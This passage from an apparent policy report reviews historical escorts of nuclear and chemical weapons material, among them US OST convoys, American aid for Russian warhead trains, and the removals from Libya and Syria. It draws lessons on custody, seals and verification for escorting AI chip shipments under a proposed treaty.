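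| Spending, in millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trailer, the Mobile Guardian Transporter | 104 | 130 | 196 |
| Other vehicles, aircraft and agents' equipment | 60 | 71 | 148 |
| Staff, travel and related costs | 118 | 149 | 144 |
| Training, security technology, communications, buildings and management | 73 | 98 | 99 |
| Total (rows may not add up because of rounding) | 354 | 449 | 587 |

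The 2027 request is 31% higher than the 2026 budget, but it would add only four full-time jobs, for a total of 506. Most of the increase would go to the new trailer, on which spending would rise by $65 million, and to a $64 million replacement for a Boeing 737 that is about 40 years old. OST would also spend $10 million on vehicles to protect convoys from drones. The plans for 2028 to 2031 range from $573 million to $618 million a year, so the higher spending would continue.

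The budget chapter does not state how many missions OST runs, so readers cannot use it to calculate the cost of a convoy. The 506 jobs include pilots, control-centre staff and office workers as well as agents. NNSA reports difficulty hiring enough agents to replace those who leave, and in 2026 it gave agents a 10% salary supplement on top of a 3.8% rise for law enforcement officers. Spending on salaries and benefits would still fall in 2027, because OST expects to employ more junior people and fewer experienced ones. Newer agents have had less time to learn how their colleagues normally behave, which matters because the programme relies on people noticing changes in one another.

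The Mobile Guardian Transporter is meant to protect the cargo better in accidents and attacks and to improve communications. *Suspended agent had 'unauthorized access' to nukes* (Bogardus, 2017) reported that, according to budget documents, it would enter service in fiscal 2024 at the earliest. NNSA now plans to complete the first production unit in fiscal 2029, and the old trailers need repairs and spare parts to stay in service until then. The programme will have cost $1.87 billion by the end of fiscal 2031. A trailer for servers would not have to keep a nuclear explosive safe in a crash, so it should be much cheaper and faster to develop. A state with an urgent deadline would probably do better to adapt existing armoured trucks than to order a new design.

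### Fifty years without lost cargo

NNSA reports that OST has never lost cargo or released radioactive material, and that it has driven more than 140 million miles without an accident that caused a death or a release. This record covers only OST's shipments, and the Air Force, which also handles nuclear weapons, has made serious custody errors.

The inspection findings are compatible with this record because OST does not rely on any one safeguard. In 2011, the agent got past the suspension list and the gate check, but other people were present in the storage area and nobody could take the cargo alone. The findings do show that individual safeguards fail more often than the delivery record suggests, and an organisation that judged itself only by whether the cargo arrived would have missed most of these failures.

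OST's record is strong evidence that it handles routine journeys, breakdowns and bad weather well, but weaker evidence that it could stop a determined attack, since such attacks would be rare even if the guards were mediocre. OST therefore tests its defences with mock battles, computer simulations of combat and studies of its weak points. Escorts for chips would need similar exercises, especially in the early months, when they would have no record.

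### One government and no dispute over the cargo

OST's work is simpler than escorting privately owned chips would be, because the United States government owns the cargo, employs the agents, controls the sites at both ends and makes the law along the route. OST agents can therefore treat anyone who tries to take the load as an attacker. The owner of private chips might challenge their transfer in court, and a sheriff with a court order might then stop the truck. It would be wrong for the escorts to use deadly force against the sheriff, and they would need to know in advance whose orders to follow.

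A single government can also keep its plans secret. OST's shipments are classified, and the government can decide which officials learn the details without having to notify foreign inspectors.

The HRP also assumes that agents owe loyalty to only one government. It screens for people who are unreliable or might betray the United States, and removes agents who disobey. A host state that vetted its chip escorts this way would get sober, disciplined people who would probably refuse a thief's bribe but follow an official order to divert the truck.

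OST also does not have to prove to a foreign government that a shipment arrived intact. The Inspector General's office that oversees it belongs to the same department and cannot always publish its findings. The office released a summary on the 2011 incident in September 2014, withdrew the report after NNSA questioned its accuracy, and reissued it a year later. The full text, with redactions, became public only in 2017, after a journalist requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. At the time of the incident, OST did not give a full account even to the American agency whose storage area the agent had entered. One of that agency's officials told the inspectors that OST had questioned him by telephone, and that he would have pursued the matter as a security incident if OST had fully explained what happened.

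## American support for moving Russian nuclear warheads by rail

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, thousands of its nuclear weapons were in countries that had agreed to give them up. Russia took them back by rail. The United States later supplied blankets, containers and railcar parts to make warhead journeys safer, and from 2002 it paid for some of the trains. Russian forces kept custody of the warheads and guarded them. Unlike OST's shipments, these carried another government's weapons, and the United States could not hold or inspect the cargo it was paying to protect.

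### Why the warheads had to move

Budjeryn (2022) puts the Soviet arsenal at about 29,000 weapons, spread over Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. About 10,000 were strategic warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. Many of the others were tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells, mines and small bombs. Ukraine had about 2,600 tactical weapons.

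Tactical weapons caused the most alarm because they were small and could sit in storage for decades with little maintenance. In October 1991 Eduard Shevardnadze, a former Soviet foreign minister, told an American diplomat that fears about them were "in great measure justified", according to Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey's *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2017). On 21 December the four states agreed to move all tactical weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992.

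The US Congress had just passed the Nunn-Lugar law, named after the senators who proposed it, which let the Pentagon spend $400 million helping the Soviet Union and its successors transport, store and destroy weapons. The programme was later renamed Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR). Supporters argued that it would protect Americans. Opponents saw it as foreign aid that would free Soviet money for new weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012).

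The aid came too late for the most urgent journeys. Before spending anything in Russia, the United States had to negotiate an agreement on customs and the legal status of its staff. The two presidents signed it on 17 June 1992, six weeks after the last train carrying tactical weapons had left Ukraine. The Pentagon also lost $218 million of the first $400 million because it did not commit the money in time, according to *Need for a Safeguards Regime for the Weapon States* (1995), a critical paper by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

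### Ukraine stops the trains

Russia therefore withdrew the tactical weapons with its own trains and crews, and Ukraine had the strongest interest of any state in checking what happened to them. On 6 February 1992 Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, said that about half of the 2,200 tactical weapons in the country had already gone. The trains stopped later that month, and in mid-March Kravchuk announced that Ukraine would send no more weapons. According to Skootsky (1995), in *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, Ukraine stopped because it lacked adequate assurances that Russia would destroy them. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Switches Signals Again on Nuclear Weapons* reported more bluntly that Russia was not dismantling them.

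The acting defence minister of Belarus also complained that there was little information about where the weapons went or how Russia would destroy them. There were reports that tactical warheads from Kazakhstan had reached Iran. The general in charge of the warheads denied that any were missing, but outsiders had no evidence beyond his statement.

In April the Ukrainian parliament asked for an international system, with Ukrainian participation, to check the destruction before any more weapons left. The United States wanted the withdrawal to continue and made clear that economic aid depended on Ukraine keeping its nuclear promises. On 16 April Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed a new agreement with a protocol on monitoring the destruction, and the trains started again within days.

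Ukraine's monitoring was simple. About ten people from the defence ministry, who had previously maintained nuclear munitions and so could recognise the warheads, supervised the loading, cleared four trains to leave, and oversaw their journey to the border. In western Ukraine, local authorities and political groups picketed the trains because they believed the cargo belonged to the Ukrainian people.

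The last train crossed into Russia on the night of 5–6 May. Military officials in Moscow announced this the next day, but Kravchuk, who was visiting Washington, told reporters that the withdrawal would finish by 1 July. His defence ministry had watched the loading but had not told him in time. Ukraine's embassy in Moscow blamed the lack of a mechanism for coordinating with the military command. On 7 May Kravchuk confirmed the withdrawal, except for the Black Sea Fleet's weapons, but the Russians counted naval weapons among those already removed. Observers on a chip convoy would need a fixed channel to the people who act on their reports, and both sides would need the same list of what was supposed to leave.

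Once the trains were in Russia, Ukraine could check much less. Oleksandr Skipalskiy, who headed Ukraine's military intelligence, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the Russians showed Ukrainian observers a building, said it was the processing facility, and let nobody in. His account needs some caution because he had opposed the transfer, was speaking decades later, and remembered a pause of nearly two months as lasting two weeks. If his account is right, the observers could confirm that weapons had left Ukraine, but they could not confirm that Russia had destroyed them, which was the assurance Kravchuk had asked for.

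Even the number of weapons is uncertain. Skootsky gives about 2,000, Budjeryn about 2,600, and RFE/RL between 2,800 and 4,200. Without a reliable inventory, an observer who counts the crates going onto a train can't tell whether any stayed behind.

Ukraine got better terms for its strategic warheads, which it still held. A statement signed by the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents in January 1994 allowed Ukraine to observe both the transfer of weapons to Russia and the dismantling of certain systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Russia also agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads. The last of these warheads left Ukraine at the end of May 1996. A state that gives up sensitive cargo has most of its bargaining power before the cargo leaves, so it should settle beforehand what its observers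 may see at the destination.

### Blankets, railcars and containers

American equipment started arriving in July 1992, and Russia used it for later journeys, mainly to storage and dismantlement sites within the country.

| American aid for warhead transport | Quantity | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured blankets | 2,520 | July 1992 to June 1993 | $3.3 million |
| Kits to convert railcars | Up to 100 cargo cars and 15 guard cars | First kits shipped in April 1994 | $20 million pledged |
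| Emergency equipment and training | No total published | 80% complete by August 1994 | $15 million allocated |
| Hardened containers | 150 | By 2003 | Not published |
| Payment for rail shipments | 153 | January 2002 to early 2003 | Not published |

The blankets were made of Kevlar, the fibre used in bulletproof vests, and protected warheads against small-arms fire. They cost about $1,300 each. The first 200 sets came from US Army depots in Europe but still took five months to arrive after the United States first offered them. The railcar conversion kits took much longer. Russia sent a sample car to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where engineers developed the kits, and the first ones left the United States 20 months after the two governments agreed on them.

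GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) that each railcar received sensors to detect tampering and intrusion, a fire detector and thermal insulation. The hardened containers were for locking warheads inside, so a thief who got into the car would still have to get through a container to reach a weapon. The kits cost about $174,000 per car, much less than OST's new trailer.

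The Americans paid for the detection and delay parts of physical protection, while Russia remained responsible for response. The Pentagon helped the guards indirectly by supplying the 15 armoured guard cars, shooting ranges, training simulators, drug and alcohol tests, and polygraphs for checking staff with access to warheads. At sites with nuclear material, the Department of Energy could give guards helmets and radios but was not allowed to provide weapons or ammunition or pay their salaries. A separate programme for nuclear material had provided nearly 600 secure trucks, railcars and protective cases by August 2007, according to NNSA (2007).

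NNSA officials defended such spending when auditors questioned whether it helped secure Russian buildings. NNSA's specialists in attack planning all agreed that transport offered the best opportunity for an open, armed theft, because attackers can choose a spot far from reinforcements with a good escape route.

### Paying for the trains

From January 2002 the Pentagon also paid for the journeys themselves. Russia's Ministry of Railways charged a tariff for every train on its tracks, and the Ministry of Defence said it could not afford the tariffs for moving warheads to storage and dismantlement sites. By early 2003 the United States had funded 153 shipments, about ten or eleven a month.

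The Pentagon estimated that these trains had carried between 2,000 and 3,000 warheads, which works out at 13 to 20 per shipment. GAO gives no cost per shipment, and later totals cannot be used to calculate one. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) reports that the Pentagon had spent $125.6 million on warhead transport by the end of September 2006, but this includes railcars, containers and maintenance as well as tariffs.

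Russia's old railcars were wearing out, and its defence ministry asked for new ones. In 2003 the Pentagon had not yet agreed, partly because the same cars could take warheads to missiles and bombers ready for use. Paying tariffs for specified journeys did not carry this risk. The Pentagon later decided to help, and by 2007 it was buying up to 100 new cars and had supported the maintenance of 200 existing ones. Giving a state secure trucks for moving chips would carry a similar risk, since the trucks could also deliver chips to an undeclared data centre.

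Russia gradually took over some of the costs. According to a 2006 assessment by the White House budget office, these included support for the emergency equipment that accompanied warhead shipments.

### What Washington could check

The 1991 act required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to certain standards, including helping to verify any weapons destruction funded by the United States and not reusing parts of destroyed warheads in new ones. In April 2002 President George W. Bush could not certify Russia's compliance with existing agreements, and all new CTR projects there stopped for a time. Congress abolished the certification requirement in 2007.

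The Pentagon also had to account for the aid every year. *22 USC 5959* requires it to determine whether recipients used the aid for its intended purpose, and GAO's *FY 2006 Annual Report on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2005) describes the auditors' duty to assess the Pentagon's account. The same provision calls for an estimate of the number and locations of Russia's tactical warheads, which suggests that Washington had no full inventory from Russia.

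Such checks work reasonably well for equipment. An auditor can find a railcar, look at its sensors and ask for the maintenance records. A tariff bill is weaker evidence, because it shows that a train ran but not what was inside. To confirm that warheads went to dismantlement and stayed there, Americans would have needed access to the inventory and to the places where the trains unloaded. Russia restricted both:

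- **The inventory.** In 1995 the two defence ministries started work on a computer system that would track all Russian warheads through 19 sites. In 2001 Russia limited it to warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Pentagon had committed $45 million by 2003, but the computers were in warehouses, and Russia had not let Americans visit the sites where it would install them.
- **The dismantlement plants.** Russia refused access to two key sites where it assembles and takes apart warheads. In November 2004 the United States showed senior Russian officials its own equivalent, the Pantex plant in Texas, but received no comparable visit in return. Russia also rejected an offer of help without access.
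- **The plutonium store.** The United States paid for a large building to hold material from dismantled warheads. In 2003 it still had no agreement on how to confirm that the plutonium put there had come from warheads.

Russia eventually allowed more access to its warhead storage sites than GAO had expected. GAO had concluded that American efforts to secure Russia's weapon sites were progressing slowly because Russia withheld access, and it saw little reason to expect a change. After a summit in 2005, Russia offered access to 15 more warhead sites, and by the end of 2006 the two American departments had improved security at 62. At some sensitive buildings for nuclear material, the two sides agreed to use remote video instead of visits. But the dismantlement plants stayed closed, so nobody on the American side could confirm what the trains had delivered.

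Russia had some reason for its refusals, since a visitor to a warhead plant might learn how the weapons work. The United States likewise protected its own secrets by keeping Russians out of the plants that make fuel for its naval reactors.

One joint project might have provided better evidence without visits. In 2001 an American and a Russian laboratory started developing a system to report the location and security of warhead containers around the clock, but they ended the work in 2007 as relations between the two countries worsened. Americans did watch an exercise in September 2003 in which Russian Interior Ministry troops guarded nuclear material on a journey by rail and road. The exercise allowed them to judge the guards' performance but provided no evidence about real shipments.

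The United States had much better evidence when it moved the cargo itself. In November 1994, Kazakhstan let two American aircraft fly about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium from its territory to Tennessee, where American staff could weigh and store it. The nuclear equipment removed from Libya in 2004 also ended up in American custody. Russia would not have handed over its warheads, so the United States could only help with limited access or not help.

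### The end of most cooperation

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the 1992 agreement, which provided the legal basis for CTR projects. The agreement expired in June 2013, and a much narrower arrangement replaced it. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and that December it ended cooperation at most of its weapons complexes and civilian nuclear sites.

Budjeryn and colleagues credit the wider programme with considerable improvements in Russian nuclear security. They also think the two countries needed to become equal partners instead of donor and recipient. Some improvements outlasted the agreement, because railcars and containers can remain useful for years, but access ended much sooner. A treaty body that relied on a host state's goodwill for its evidence could likewise lose that evidence just when the body was most suspicious of the state.

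### What this kind of aid could do for chip convoys

An outside government or treaty body could pay for lockable crates, tamper sensors, tracking equipment and secure trucks without sending foreign guards. This would make theft harder, and host states would probably find it easier to accept than foreign escorts. The aid would be most useful in states that want to protect their chips but lack the money or equipment.

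The same arrangement for AI chips would do little to reassure other states about the host. Suppose a treaty body paid for 153 truckloads of eight-chip H100 servers and afterwards knew only that the trucks had carried between 2,000 and 3,000 servers. The difference of 1,000 servers would be enough for more than 300 covered clusters under the MIRI draft.

A funder could get better evidence by attaching the right conditions to its payments. It could pay a carrier only after inspectors had matched serial numbers at departure and arrival, and insist on receiving the tracking data directly. Russia's main reason for refusing access would also apply less to servers, since most are commercial products and inspectors can count them without learning how to build a weapon. Owners might still worry about the stored data, but they could remove or erase the drives before the journey.

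These conditions and the equipment would need to be in place before the first truck left. Even blankets from existing stock took longer to reach Russia than the MIRI draft's 120 days, so a chip agreement on that timetable would have to use crates, sensors and trucks that are already available.

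## Removing Libya's nuclear equipment and Syria's chemical weapons

Russia accepted American railcars and money but never let the Americans hold its warheads. Libya let foreigners take its nuclear equipment out of the country in 2004, and Syria let them take its chemical weapons in 2013–14. Libya agreed in peacetime to end its isolation, while Syria agreed during a civil war, after the United States had threatened to attack. Both governments controlled the overland journey, and foreign crews took over at the airport or port.

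### The airlift from Tripoli

On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with American and British officials, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It had bought most of its nuclear equipment abroad, much of it from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. Some of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were still in their original packaging.

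Paula DeSutter, the State Department official in charge of verification, described the first removal to the Senate in detail (*Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, 2004). On 8 January the three governments agreed on a checklist of the items to take out first. American and British teams arrived in Libya on 18 January, and the next day diplomats in Vienna settled how the IAEA would take part.

The most sensitive items were the designs for a nuclear weapon, which Libya handed over on 20 January. Two IAEA officials were present while American and British experts examined them. Both officials came from states that already had nuclear weapons, presumably so that their countries would learn nothing new from the designs. The officials put the documents under IAEA seal, and State Department staff flew them out on a chartered aircraft two days later. Seals show whether someone has opened a package, though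 they cannot prevent it. Two IAEA officials later watched the Americans break the seals in Washington, so the agency could confirm that nobody had opened the package on the way.

The heavier equipment followed within days. Tobey (2014), in *A message from Tripoli, Part 4*, describes the loading, partly from the recollections of Donald Mahley, who led the American team in Libya. A US Air Force C-17 with its insignia painted over landed at night on a former American air base outside Tripoli. Americans, Britons and Libyans worked together for almost five hours to load 17 pallets. The cargo included centrifuges, the uranium hexafluoride that centrifuges enrich, documents and the guidance systems of five SCUD-C missiles. Without those guidance systems, none of Libya's SCUD-Cs worked.

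The aircraft took 55,000 pounds (25 tonnes) to Knoxville, Tennessee, and the nuclear cargo continued by road to the government complex at Oak Ridge. DeSutter and Tobey date the flight to 26 January, while the Federal Register (2004), the US government's official gazette, dates it to the 27th. The gazette records that the four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride were not certified for transport, so the Department of Energy had to grant a national security exemption. Any hurried removal may need such an exemption, and the parties would do well to agree beforehand who can grant one.

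The IAEA (2004) announced that sensitive items had left Libya under its supervision, with the Americans and British providing "logistical support", whereas DeSutter presented the removal as an American and British operation that IAEA officials accompanied. In both accounts, IAEA staff were present for the inventory and packing and sealed some of the items. The agency's inspectors also measured two of the cylinders in Libya and found natural uranium in one and depleted uranium in the other, so they did not have to rely on labels. But once the aircraft landed, the United States had physical custody of everything, which Libya came to resent.

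### Fifty-five trailers in eight days

The airlift carried less than 5% of the total weight, according to *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham* (Abraham, 2004). Most of the rest went by sea in March on an American merchant ship, the *Industrial Challenger*, which carried additional centrifuge parts, more than 38 tons of special steel, five SCUD-C missiles with their launchers, and parts of a factory for converting uranium. IAEA inspectors were in Libya from 28 February to 9 March to witness the removal of the centrifuge equipment.

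Mahley had eight days to load 55 trailer loads. Libyan drivers delivered only ten in the first three days, and at that rate about half the cargo would have missed the ship. Mahley complained to Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence. After midnight, the Libyans closed the roads between the depots and the docks to civilian traffic, which even a well-armed foreign escort could not have done. The rest of the cargo arrived on time.

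Official figures for the weight of this shipment differ by a factor of two. A White House spokesman quoted by Arab News (2004) said it weighed 500 tons when the ship left. That September, DeSutter (2004), in *Completion of Verification Work in Libya*, put it at more than 1,000 metric tons, and Tobey also gives 1,000 tons. The later figure, about 18 tonnes per trailer, is probably better, since the spokesman may have counted only the nuclear equipment. Weight is a poor way to check such a cargo because a missing crate of centrifuge parts would hardly change the total.

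The State Department had spent about $2.5 million from its Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund by late February, before the ship sailed. American sanctions blocked most government spending in Libya, and this fund was one of the few that could legally pay for the work. Without it, legal obstacles might have delayed the removal, as they had delayed the first American aid to Russia.

A third shipment carried more than 15 kg of highly enriched uranium in fresh reactor fuel to Russia. IAEA inspectors sealed the fuel before it left. Libya, Russia and the IAEA had signed a contract for the transfer in February.

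### Checking the cargo after it arrived

Removing the equipment gave inspectors time to study it. According to an August 2004 IAEA report on Libya's safeguards agreement, they were by then analysing the full inventory in the United States to check whether Libya's declarations were complete.

Even so, inspectors could not tell from the cargo alone whether Libya had handed over everything. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and received large numbers of parts for them, but the cargo contained no rotors, the parts that spin. Libya might have hidden the rotors or never received them. The IAEA's earlier report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004), explains that full verification also required inquiries among foreign suppliers and middlemen. Inspectors of AI chips would similarly need manufacturers' sales records to judge whether the servers that arrive are all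 that a state has.

In October 2003, other states stopped a ship and officials seized its cargo, but they overlooked one container of centrifuge parts. The container reached Libya in March 2004, after the government had renounced the programme. Libya told the IAEA about it and then sent it out of the country. If Libya had not reported the container, the January inventories would not have revealed it, because it had not yet arrived.

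The IAEA found it practically impossible to prove or disprove Libya's statement that it had received no other weapon designs. Chips are easier to account for than design documents, at least once inspectors have a reliable list of the chips, because documents can be copied without leaving a gap in an inventory.

Some material stayed in Libya, including 6,367 drums of uranium ore concentrate. Libyan workers needed several months to rearrange the drums so that inspectors could count them. The inspectors then confirmed the total, measured the contents of 160 randomly chosen drums, and weighed and sampled another 23. All the weights matched Libya's declarations. Loading the well-packed cargo onto the C-17 had taken only one night, so counting badly stored goods can take far longer than moving goods that are packed well. A consolidation site should therefore store its chips so that inspectors can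 reach every serial number.

### Seven casks and an empty aircraft

Five years later Libya still had 5.2 kg of highly enriched uranium at Tajoura, near Tripoli, in spent fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2009 HEU shipment from Libya detailed* (2010). Even in fresh fuel, this amount would almost certainly have fallen just short of the 5 kg of uranium-235 needed for Category I. In October 2009 Libya signed similar agreements with the United States and Russia to send the fuel to Russia.

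A Russian cargo aircraft was due to collect the fuel on 21 November, but the day before, Libya ordered the visiting American and Russian specialists to stop their preparations. The aircraft came two days late, waited, and left empty early on 25 November. This account comes from a secret cable, U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya Halts Highly Enriched Uranium Fuel Transfer* (2009). The public learned of the dispute a year later, when WikiLeaks released the embassy's messages (The Moscow Times, *Memos Reveal US Libya Standoff Over Uranium*, 2010).

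By then the fuel was in seven five-ton transport casks. Each cask had two IAEA seals, which were adequate for a journey but not for storage. On their last visit, the American specialists had seen a single guard with a gun, and they did not know whether it was loaded. They asked for more guards and asked the director to disconnect the loading crane so that an intruder could not use it to move the casks. They also warned that the fuel would heat up and might crack the casks within three months. Returning the fuel to storage would not be simple, because nobody had ever removed spent fuel from such casks to do that.

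On 27 November Saif al-Islam al-Qadhafi, a son of the Libyan leader, told the American ambassador why Libya had stopped the shipment. He said Libya was "fed up" with the slow improvement in relations and had not received the "compensation" it expected for giving up its weapons, such as military equipment and help with civilian nuclear projects. He also complained that the centrifuges removed in 2004 were in the United States instead of under IAEA control, which he called a "big insult to the Leader" (U.S. Embassy Tripoli, *Libyans Seek Renewed Commitment from U.S*, 2009). Lewis's *On Spinning Libyan Centrifuges* reports that American officials told Libya in December that they had destroyed the centrifuges.

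The ambassador blamed Libya's own bureaucracy for many of the delays and refused to trade specific favours for the fuel. Libya asked instead for a message of commitment from a senior American. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called Kusa, by then foreign minister, on 3 December. The three governments had set up a committee in 2004 to resolve remaining disputes, but the embassy credited Clinton's call with the progress.

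Meanwhile, security at Tajoura improved. On 6 December visiting American specialists confirmed that there were more armed guards and that staff had disconnected the crane. They also found the seals intact, and their measurements showed that the fuel in the casks had not changed, according to U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libyan HEU Shipment Secure; No Decision Yet Regarding Next Steps* (2009). The seals and measurements gave them evidence about the days they were away. Inspectors of a stalled chip convoy could also check seals, but servers give off no radiation to measure through the packaging, so if a seal were broken, the inspectors would have to open the crates.

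The specialists had said they needed Libya's approval by 10 December for a flight that month. Libya gave its approval in a letter dated 15 December, according to U.S. Embassy Tripoli's *Libya HEU Update* (2009). The aircraft still left Tripoli with all seven casks on 21 December and reached Russia the same day.

The United States could make few threats against Libya without making the fuel less safe. The US embassy wanted to keep the dispute out of the press because publicity might have attracted thieves to the poorly guarded site. For the same reason, observers on a chip convoy would need a confidential way to report a halt. The parties would also need to agree in advance on where a stopped shipment may wait, who guards it and whether the observers may stay with it. Crated servers would not overheat as spent fuel can, but a long halt would give a host state time to tamper with them.

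### From Syrian storage sites to the sea

The removal of Syria's chemical weapons followed a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Western governments blamed Syrian forces, and the United States threatened to intervene. Russia then proposed a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons by June 2014. In October 2013, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up a Joint Mission with the United Nations to oversee the work.

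Syria could not safely destroy some of the chemicals at home, so they had to be shipped out by sea. Several states and organisations divided up the tasks.

| Stage | Who did the work |
|---|---|
| Packing and the road to the port of Latakia | The Syrian government, whose forces guarded the convoys |
| Checking the chemicals before loading | The OPCW–UN Joint Mission |
| Carrying them out to sea | A Danish cargo ship, the *Ark Futura*, and a Norwegian one, the *Taiko* |
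| Protecting the ships | Warships from Denmark, Norway, Russia, China and Britain, and at first also from Syria |
| Advising on the chemicals on board | Finnish experts on the Danish ship |
| Moving the most dangerous chemicals to another ship | The Italian port of Gioia Tauro |
| Destruction | The American ship *Cape Ray*, and commercial plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States |

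Syria's declared stockpile was about 1,300 tons, according to Channel 4 News (2014). It filled 182 shipping containers, with about seven tons in each.

The most dangerous chemicals, including about 20 tonnes of mustard agent, should have left Syria by 31 December 2013. The first load did not leave until 7 January 2014, when trucks brought chemicals from two sites to Latakia, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *First priority chemicals in Syria transported to Latakia* (2014). That load was nine containers, about 5% of the eventual number. Gulf News' *Syria begins removal of chemical arms material* attributed the delay to the war, bad weather, bureaucracy and technical problems. Because the Syrian government controlled the roads while fighting a war on them, outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether a delay was unavoidable or deliberate.

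The Danish ship stayed at sea after the first load to wait for more, according to the OPCW statement in Euronews' *First batch of chemical weapons leaves Syria* (2014). Syria's delays on land therefore kept other countries' crews and warships at sea longer. These countries supplied their own ships, so much of the operation's cost is spread over national budgets and no single total covers it.

Syria had made three shipments by 10 February 2014. UN News' *More chemical arms material leaves Syria, joint OPCW-UN mission confirms* reported that the Joint Mission then urged Syria to make "systematic, predictable and high-volume movements". Predictable convoys help inspectors and ships to be in the right place, but they also help attackers. Syria could have given the Joint Mission a reliable schedule and kept it secret from everyone else. The last declared chemicals left Latakia on 23 June, five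 and a half months after the first.

### Warships from rival powers

The escort was unusual because its members were not all allies. It had one group of Danish, Norwegian and British warships under a Danish commodore and another of Russian and Chinese warships under Russian command, according to MarineLink's *Ships Remove More Chemical Materials from Syria*. Neither group had to take orders from the other, but each could see whether the cargo ships arrived and left as agreed. The British ships joined the escort only in international waters, according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *Third shipment of chemical weapons leaves the Syrian port of Lattakia* (2014).

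The warships' crews could protect the cargo from attack but could not see what was in the containers. The escort gave other governments useful assurance only because the Joint Mission had checked the chemicals before loading. Those checks at Latakia could reveal a loss on the road only if inspectors had a reliable record of what had been at the storage sites. A mixed escort for chips would likewise depend on serial-number checks.

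Russia had proposed the deal and so had a reason to want it to succeed. Kane and Bleek (2016), in *Preparing for the next WMD elimination mission*, judge that cooperation between the United States and Russia has been essential to authorising and carrying out most or all such removals. If the two powers had disagreed about whether Syria was keeping its promises, their warships could have been at Latakia with conflicting orders.

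### How the removals compare

| | Libya, 2004 | Libya, 2009 | Syria, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | About 25 tonnes by air and 1,000 by sea | 5.2 kg of uranium in seven casks | About 1,300 tons in 182 containers |
| Time taken | 38 days from announcement to airlift, 78 to the ship's departure | 54 days from the agreement with the United States, including a month's delay | About eight months from the start of the Joint Mission to the last load |
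| Consent | Voluntary, encouraged by the prospect of better relations | Given, withdrawn and given again | Given under threat of attack |
| Main parties | Libya, the United States, Britain and the IAEA | Libya, Russia, the United States and the IAEA | Ten states, the OPCW and the UN |
| Who carried weapons | Probably only Libyan forces on land | Libyan guards at the site | Syrian forces on land, several navies at sea |

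Both Libyan shipments in 2004 took less than the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for consolidation. This is encouraging, but the shipments came from one cooperative government with a short list of known sites. Most chip owners would be private companies, and many would expect their servers to run again at the destination.

The number of parties does not seem to explain why Syria took longer. The published delays occurred before the cargo reached the ships, on the part of the journey that Syria alone controlled. Kane and Bleek also report that the United States and its partners were well prepared, having spent months planning before the Ghouta attack and already having suitable technology for destroying the chemicals. They contrast this with the usual removal, which they compare to a "pickup game" in which the participants have to improvise their organisation each time.

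Armed protection had little effect on how quickly the material was removed. Neither DeSutter nor Tobey mentions armed American or British guards in Libya, and the warships off Syria could not make trucks leave their depots sooner. Threats and rewards from outside had more effect. The United States eased its sanctions on Libya after each of the three phases of the work in 2004, starting with travel restrictions and ending with the release of more than $1 billion in frozen assets. By 2009 Libya had received those rewards, and the fuel at Tajoura was one of the few things it could still withhold. A treaty body that pays for chip shipments should therefore hold back part of the payment until the last load arrives.

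### What nobody had declared

Escorts can only account for declared cargo. If a state owns 1,000 servers but declares only 900, escorts can deliver all 900 with matching records without detecting the other 100.

The removal kept a large stock of chemicals out of the war in Syria, but its excellent delivery record was no evidence that Syria had given up all its chemical weapons. Two years after the last shipment, Kane and Bleek listed Syria, Libya and Iraq among the states that had never completely disarmed. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Neither finding means that the escorts or the Joint Mission lost a container.

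Libya is a more troubling example because foreign experts had much better access there. The Americans and British visited scores of sites and interviewed dozens of scientists and officials. In September 2004 DeSutter told Congress that they had verified "with reasonable certainty" that Libya had eliminated its weapons programmes or arranged to do so. Yet according to Tobey, after Qadhafi fell, the new government acknowledged chemical munitions that Libya had never declared.

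Kane and Bleek recommend continued monitoring after a removal, with access to people, documents and industry. They warn that this work may conflict with the short-term aim of removing dangerous material. In Libya, for example, the Americans removed the most sensitive equipment in the first phase and left most of the interviews until the third. That order made sense because the equipment was the greater danger, but Libya's own list determined much of what the first convoys collected.

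## Armed ships carrying plutonium fuel between Europe and Japan

Ships have carried plutonium from Europe to Japan since 1992, and since 1999 the cargo ships have had their own guns and police. By contrast, several navies lent warships for a few months to guard Syria's chemicals at sea. Although the United States neither sends nor receives the plutonium fuel, the ships carrying it must meet security terms that the United States agreed with Japan, because much of the plutonium comes from American uranium. A state that supplies AI chips could claim a similar right to set security terms for later shipments of those chips.

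### Why Japan had plutonium in Europe

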